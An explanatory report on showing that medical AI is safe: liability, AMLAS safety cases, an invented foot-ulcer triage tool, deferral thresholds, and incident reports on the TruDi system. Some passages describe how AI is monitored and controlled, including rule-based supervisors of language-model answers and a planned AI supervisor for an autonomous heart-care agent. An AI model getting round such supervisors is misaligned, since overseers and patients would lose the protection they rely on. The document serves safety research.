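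Developers have a stronger reason to fix faults if they accept liability, as the maker of the eye-screening system LumineticsCore does by contract. Such a promise may cover only the approved conditions of use, so a clinic that used the wrong camera could lose its protection. Accepting liability may also give a developer a reason to make its system refer more people than necessary, because a patient who goes blind after a missed diagnosis may sue, but one who makes an unnecessary trip to a specialist probably won't.

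A patient who acts on a chatbot's advice without seeing a clinician has the weakest legal position. If someone with chest pain stays at home on a chatbot's advice and has a heart attack, there is no clinician to sue. To win a case against the company, the patient would have to prove that they would otherwise have gone to hospital in time, which is hard. The company's terms of service may also limit what it has to pay, as Doctronic's originally did.

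The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, that enters the market after 9 December 2026. This should make it easier to sue developers in EU countries, though Tambone and colleagues note that the effect will depend partly on how each country implements the change. The revised law does not apply in England, where Lawton and colleagues think similar reforms may be needed.

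Lawton and colleagues also propose designing the software differently. Instead of recommending insulin to a patient with diabetes, a system could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment. The doctor and patient would then choose together. The group thinks clinicians should be much more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understand and have made themselves. The developer could still be liable for a faulty prediction. The FDA's January 2026 revision may push American developers away from this design, since it makes software that offers a single recommendation easier to sell.

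## Showing that a medical AI system is safe enough to use

A safety case uses evidence to argue for a claim about a system's safety in a stated setting. It addresses how often mistakes will happen in a particular clinic, which the clinic can't learn from a law that requires a competent overseer or a contract that settles who pays for a mistake.

### A photograph of a foot

Imagine a tool for community nurses who visit people with diabetes at home to dress foot ulcers. An infected ulcer can cost the patient the foot, so at every visit the nurse has to judge whether the patient needs hospital treatment that day. With the tool, the nurse photographs the ulcer on a phone. The software then either clears the patient until the next visit or sends the photograph to a foot specialist. No specialist reviews the patients it clears, so for them the tool is autonomous. (The tool and all its figures are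 invented.)

The claim might be that, of the patients the tool clears, at most 1 in 1,000 has an infection that needs hospital treatment that day. It might apply to adults with diabetes and an open foot ulcer, where the phone is one of two named models, trained nurses return within two days, and a specialist is on call. It would not cover children, burns or other phone models.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it depends on how patients would be assessed without the tool. If nurses working alone miss 3 in 1,000, the tool would make patients safer. If a specialist already examines every patient and misses 1 in 5,000, it could make them less safe.

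The argument has to cover every step between the ulcer and the treatment, and an accurate model ensures only one of them. The photograph must show the infection, the model must detect it, the nurse must act on the result, and the specialist must answer in time.

### AMLAS and what its trial in healthcare found hard

The University of York's method for building such an argument about a machine-learning component is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The team first works out the safety requirements for the whole system, then goes through six stages:

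1. Scoping: the team works out which safety requirements depend on the model. In the foot example, recognising an infection does, but getting the patient to hospital doesn't.
2. Requirements: it turns these into things it can measure, such as the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the range of lighting in which the limit must hold.
3. Data management: it shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Photographs from a bright hospital clinic would not be very relevant to a dim bedroom.
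4. Model learning: it builds the model and logs the important choices, such as accepting more false alarms to miss fewer infections.
5. Verification: it tests the model against each requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: it puts the model into the real service and checks that the requirements still hold.

Each stage produces part of the final safety case, and the team can go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

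*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) examined whether AMLAS suits healthcare. Researchers from NHS Digital and York held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, so that the company's staff can coach them. English standards already require a clinical safety case for health software, so the researchers and the industry were already familiar with the idea.

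Both manufacturers thought they could follow the method, but in their existing practice they judged safety mostly by performance figures such as sensitivity, without tracing those figures back to what could go wrong in the wider service. One said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. But a model that performs well on average can still work badly for a particular group of patients.

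Data were another difficulty. The manufacturers used records from partner hospitals, which leave out people who never attend. They had not set explicit safety requirements for their data, and the group could not agree on where distribution shift belonged among AMLAS's four data qualities. One manufacturer said it might struggle to find extra data to set aside for verification. The review called for clinicians to take part in the safety assessment, but their time was scarce.

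The largest gap was that AMLAS ends at deployment. Laher and colleagues wanted it to add stages for monitoring and changing a model in use, and to divide duties more clearly between the manufacturer and the hospital. Their review is evidence that the method is workable, but not that it makes products safer. The manufacturers discussed the stages without building a full AMLAS safety case. York's programme funded the work, and employees of two health technology companies co-wrote the review.

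*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) repeats AMLAS's central warning that a safety argument means little outside the wider system and its context. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imagined AI pump that adjusts insulin in intensive care. The paper lists trust, workload and loss of skill among what tests of an algorithm leave out.

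### Hazards, evidence and controls

For the foot tool, the wider system includes the nurse, the phone, the patient's home and the specialist's rota. A safety team would list what could go wrong in each, what evidence it needs, and how to limit the harm:

| Hazard | Evidence needed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph is dark, blurred or of the wrong area | Photographs that ordinary nurses took in patients' homes | An input check that asks for a retake, then sends the case to the specialist |
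| The infection is deep and does not show | Patients' later diagnoses, not just a specialist's opinion of the same photograph | The nurse also checks for fever and spreading pain, and either one overrules a clear result |
| The model misses redness on dark skin | Separate sensitivity figures by skin tone, with enough infections in each group | Deferral to the specialist wherever the evidence is thin |
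| The nurse trusts a clear result over an obvious warning sign | Tests in which nurses receive some wrong results | The nurse records an opinion before seeing the result |
| The phone has no signal, or the specialist is busy | Measured waiting times, including nights and weekends | A fallback service: a staffed phone line and same-day transport to a clinic |
| The model gets worse after a software update or a change in patients | Follow-up of every cleared patient | A stop rule that suspends clearing |

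The safety case should cover the fallback service, because a patient whose input the software rejects still has to be assessed some other way. In the Thai eye clinics, the software rejected poor photographs as designed, and patients then faced another trip. The fallback service also needs to be available out of hours, so that a nurse who gets no result at 7 p.m. on a Friday can call someone.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever*, argue that researchers should study how an AI system passes a case to a doctor, because the doctor can miss a problem when given too little information or too much. If the foot tool sends a specialist a photograph without the patient's temperature, for example, the specialist could be no better informed than the software.

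### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the model gives each photograph an estimated risk of urgent infection. The software clears patients whose risk is below a threshold and defers the rest to the specialist. Among 10,000 visits, 200 patients have an urgent infection:

| Clear the patient if the risk is below | Patients cleared | Infections missed | Photographs for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 2 (1 in 2,000 cleared) | 6,000 |
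| 0.5% | 7,000 | 9 (1 in 778) | 3,000 |
| 2% | 9,000 | 29 (1 in 310) | 1,000 |

Only the strictest threshold meets the claim. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.5% saves the specialist 3,000 reviews, but the software misses seven more infections, or about two for every 1,000 reviews saved. Raising it again to 2% adds ten missed infections for every 1,000 further reviews saved. The software clears the easiest cases first, so each further step towards automation leads to more missed infections per review saved.

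A strict threshold has its own risk if the specialist can't keep up. If the specialist has time to read only 3,000 of the 6,000 photographs and reads them in random order, about 99 patients with urgent infections will wait. Reading the highest-risk photographs first would catch most of these infections sooner.

Testing the claim also takes many patients. Under the 3/n bound used for Utah's prescribing trials, the team would need to clear about 3,000 patients without missing an infection, which means about 7,500 visits at the strictest threshold. Even a tool that misses an infection in only 1 of every 2,000 cleared patients would have just a 22% chance of clearing 3,000 without a miss. A fairer test would include more patients and allow a few misses.

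### If a specialist reviews every photograph

If a specialist reviews all 10,000 photographs and can overrule the software before a clear result takes effect, the tool becomes assistive. The safety case then has to show that the specialist and the software are safe together. The accuracy of the risk estimate matters less, because no patient depends on it alone.

But the specialist may not catch all nine infections that the software misses at the 0.5% threshold. If four of them don't show in the photograph, the specialist can catch at most five, and perhaps fewer if a "clear" label makes the specialist look less carefully. The team would therefore need to test how well specialists do when they can see the software's answer. The team would also still need the evidence on photograph quality and on the nurse's other checks.

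Review also adds delay. At two minutes per photograph, specialists would need 333 hours to review all 10,000, compared with 100 hours for the 3,000 that the software would have deferred. A service with that much specialist time might not need the software to clear anyone, and could use it only to sort the photographs by urgency. A service without the time would have either a queue or hurried reviews, and its safety case would have to include the harm from both.

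### Confidence on unfamiliar photographs

Using a risk threshold to decide when to defer to a clinician works only if the risk estimates are roughly right. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. A team can check calibration on test data, but the result may not hold for cases unlike those tested.

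Many neural networks calculate confidence in a way that makes this problem worse. The network gives each possible answer a score and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the scores for "urgent" and "clear" are u and c, then

estimated risk = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^c).

Suppose a nurse photographs a foot with a clean white dressing still covering the ulcer. The network can only score the photograph as "urgent" or "clear", with no option for a photograph that doesn't show an ulcer. It detects nothing red or black, so it gives "urgent" a score of 1 and "clear" a score of 9. The estimated risk is therefore 0.03%, and the software clears the patient even at the strictest threshold.

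Jia and colleagues note that confidence scores do tend to be higher for correct answers than for errors or unfamiliar inputs, though neural networks are often overconfident and researchers haven't agreed on the best way to measure confidence. A separate monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data before anyone relies on the model's answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, a car system with a safety case that includes such a monitor. In the foot example, a monitor might catch the dressing, but it would probably accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of an ulcer with a deep infection underneath.

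Goodman and Morgan raise the same concern about AI agents that work alone and call a doctor for difficult cases. The doctor may hear of a problem only if the AI asks for help, even though developers often describe the doctor as "on the loop", which suggests that the doctor is watching everything.

### Delegating only some cases

Jia and colleagues propose sorting cases into three pathways: AI only, clinician only, and clinician and AI together. The choice depends on the type of task, the patient's history and other results, how serious a mistake would be, the model's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the model and clinicians. Earlier proposals relied mainly on the model's confidence and its answer. Under one, the AI would decide whenever it was confident, even about a possible cancer.

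Their example is COBIx, software that classifies biopsies of the large bowel as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. About 30 to 40% of these biopsies are normal. Under the proposal, the software could report a biopsy without a pathologist only if the slide was good enough, the model classified the tissue as normal with high confidence, and the doctor who took the biopsy had also seen a normal bowel through the camera. A pathologist would review every biopsy that the model classified as abnormal or doubtful, and every biopsy where the camera examination was abnormal, regardless of the model's confidence.

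Some patients' slides would go straight to a pathologist because of their medical history. For example, COBIx has not learned to recognise graft-versus-host disease, a rare disease in which transplanted cells attack the body, so it would not be used for patients who have had a stem cell transplant.

The camera examination is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the slide. If the software cleared 2% of abnormal biopsies, and 10% of abnormal biopsies came from a bowel that looked normal, both checks would miss 0.2% of abnormal biopsies, assuming the two kinds of error were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because mild or early disease is hard to see both through a camera and under a microscope. The nurse's temperature reading is a similar check on the foot tool, and it will also miss some patients.

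The approach may save less time than it appears to. Suppose that 35 of 100 biopsies are normal and take a pathologist one minute each, while the other 65 take five minutes each. If the software reported all 35, pathologists would read 35% fewer biopsies but save less than 10% of their time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also warn that trainees learn from simple cases, and that pathologists who rarely see normal tissue may start to diagnose disease too often.

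Jia and colleagues, two of whom co-founded the company behind COBIx, describe a possible workflow but give no results from using it. They also write that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use, which overlooks the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR. Still, their design allows autonomy where a second source of information supports it, which is better than relying on the model's confidence alone.

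### Supervising a language model with fixed rules

A language model's output is harder to sort than a biopsy because it can contain several pieces of advice. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a supervisor that checks each answer against 15 fixed rules, grouped into five "gates". The gates check that:

- the answer comes in the required format
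- it stays within its permitted role, for example by not giving patients a diagnosis
- it acknowledges missing or contradictory information
- any record it opened belongs to the right patient
- it becomes more cautious, not less, when information is removed.

The supervisor approves an answer, asks the model to repair it, blocks it or passes the case to a clinician. It allows at most two repair attempts. The researchers tried it with five models, none of them among today's strongest, on two sets of 200 scenarios. In the "handoff" version, a message telling the user to consult a health care provider replaced any answer that the supervisor blocked or escalated. Without handoff, the user got the original answer. The results on the invented scenarios, with the supervisor's most extensive repair method, were:

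| Model | Violations, no supervisor | Violations, with handoff | Violations, without handoff | Answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |

With handoff, violations stayed at or below 6% for every model and version of the supervisor. But Qwen's rate was low because the supervisor withheld almost half of its answers. A clinic using Qwen would need clinicians for all those cases, while one using Sonnet would rarely need them. The weaker models were also much less safe without handoff, so a result from a supervised service is weak evidence of how the same model would perform alone.

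A "violation" here means that an answer broke one of the supervisor's own rules, so a low rate after supervision is unsurprising. A larger test with Llama 3.1 70B used 2,935 scenarios based on real patients at three hospital sites, and no rule violations reached users when handoff was on. An emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from this test to check whether the approved answers were medically sound, and rated 5 of 30 approved answers as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

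With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. Even 7% would be far too high for a system that advises patients on its own. Fixed rules can catch an answer about the wrong patient, but not a well-formatted answer that misreads a blood test.

The other 20 outputs were the messages that replaced intercepted answers. The physician rated none of them as harmful but found that all lacked critical information. No clinician took over these cases in the study. The safety of the handoff therefore depends on whether someone helps the patient after the message appears, which the researchers did not test.

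### From silent running to routine use

Tests on stored cases can't show how a system will perform in a particular clinic. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes silent trials, or shadow mode, as a step between development and use. The software runs on current patients' data, but its answers don't affect their care. Mass General Brigham tested the revised Epic sepsis model this way, with the scores hidden from clinicians.

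For the foot tool, nurses could take photographs for several months while treating patients as usual, without seeing the software's answers. The team would then compare those answers with what happened to each patient. This would show how many photographs the software rejects, how common urgent infections are, and which infections it would have missed. Because the nurses would not see the answers, the study could not test whether a nurse who sees "clear" stops looking for a fever.

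A prospective trial could test that. Researchers would randomly assign some nursing teams to use the tool and others to work as usual, then count infections treated late, amputations and unnecessary trips to hospital. Late treatment is more common than amputation, so the trial could detect a difference in late treatment with fewer patients.

If the results are good, the service can release the tool in stages, with less specialist review at each stage, as Utah planned for Doctronic. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the nursing service's plan should state beforehand how many cleared patients each stage needs and how many misses would end that stage.

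Reviewing a sample, as in Utah's last phase, is a poor way to find rare errors. At the strictest threshold, the tool misses two infections among 4,000 cleared patients. A random review of 5% of those patients has only about a 10% chance of including either one, and even if it does, the specialist may not see the infection in the photograph. A better method would be to record every cleared patient's condition at the next visit and check hospital admissions.

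With that follow-up, the service could set a stop rule, such as suspending automatic clearing if the tool misses three infections in any block of 1,000 cleared patients. A tool that misses 1 in 2,000 would trigger the rule by chance in about 1.4% of blocks. If its performance worsened to 1 miss in 200, it would trigger the rule in about 88% of blocks. Several patients could still come to harm before automatic clearing was suspended, so the team should also suspend the tool for other reasons, such as an unapproved phone update or a sudden rise in rejected photographs.

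Monitoring like this is still uncommon. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring after release but offered little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Hospitals have few standard methods for deciding when a change is large enough to act on, or when to return to an earlier version or retire a system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes one attempt at monitoring, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI, which covers imaging software at several facilities. When performance falls or results disagree, staff can review the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring.

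### What incident reports can show

Incident reports may be the first sign of a problem that testing missed. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in roughly the first three years TruDi was on the market. In 2021, TruDi's distributor, Acclarent, announced that the system now used machine learning. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

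Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one report, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

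The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but this doesn't show that the risk per operation rose. To calculate that risk, investigators would need to know how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it nine times as often after the change, the number of reports per operation would be about the same. The FDA also warns that its reports may be incomplete, may describe the same incident twice and can't establish a cause alone. Reports can also understate a problem, since a surgeon may not realise the display was wrong.

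A recall offers firmer evidence of one fault. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), certain software versions showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The agency attributed the error to a "software design change" and listed skull damage and leaking brain fluid among the possible harms. The record doesn't mention AI or explain the two strokes, which followed operations with a balloon. But it confirms that a software change could make the display wrong, which is a good reason to repeat part of the safety case after each update.

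If the lawsuits' account is right, TruDi also shows a limit of having an expert in the loop. A qualified surgeon held the instrument and could have stopped at any time, but was relying on the display to locate the instrument and may have had no other way to notice in time that the display was wrong.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports in FDA data from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. Reuters also cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, with 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules,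 but the figures don't show how many of the faults involved the AI itself.

### Safety cases for systems that act

An AI agent that can change a patient's treatment needs a safety case for each thing it may do. Liu and Liu propose pairing their autonomy safety case with a "scope of practice", a record of what the system may do and under what conditions. The safety case links each permission to evidence from where the system is used and lists the remaining risks. If those conditions are not met, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level of autonomy or stop.

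The foot tool's scope of practice might allow automatic clearing (level A3) only with an approved phone and a specialist on call. If the specialist became unavailable, the tool could drop to advising the nurse (A1), with a warning that no one had confirmed its advice. That would be safe only if the nurse could judge the ulcer without the tool. Liu and Liu illustrate their proposal with examples but have not tested it, and they call for independent research on whether it is practical and how it affects care.

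The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, is trying to build such a system for heart disease. Its *ADVOCATE* programme aims to produce an AI agent that can adjust a patient's appointments, drugs, diet and exercise without a clinician approving each change. A second AI system would supervise the agent after release. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist, so requiring a cardiologist to approve every change could leave many patients waiting.

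ARPA-H has budgeted $62.7 million over four years and chosen three teams to build clinical agents for people with heart failure. One team, Updoc, uses a language model to talk to the patient, but rules written by clinicians must approve each action. Like the rules that Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran tested, these could block a forbidden dose but might allow a permitted dose that is wrong for the patient.

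Stanford University is building the supervisor, which is meant to catch more than broken rules. It first filters out unusual cases, then applies rules, then has another AI agent investigate the claims that need closer attention and explain its verdict. Like the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals, it will probably miss errors caused by facts missing from the record, unless it can request a new blood test or call the patient.

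Wide autonomy also makes it harder to show that a system is safe. A team can base its safety case for the foot tool mainly on the tool's limits, since it can only clear a patient or call a specialist. The more freely an agent can act, the more the team has to show that it will behave well even where nothing constrains it. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) calls this the argument the field is currently least equipped to make.

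ADVOCATE includes several steps that a good safety case would need. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. The teams building the agents must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente plans to run them in shadow mode and in randomised trials. The trials could show whether patients do better with an agent than with usual care. In places without a cardiologist, the trials should also record how long patients wait for a human after the agent escalates their case.
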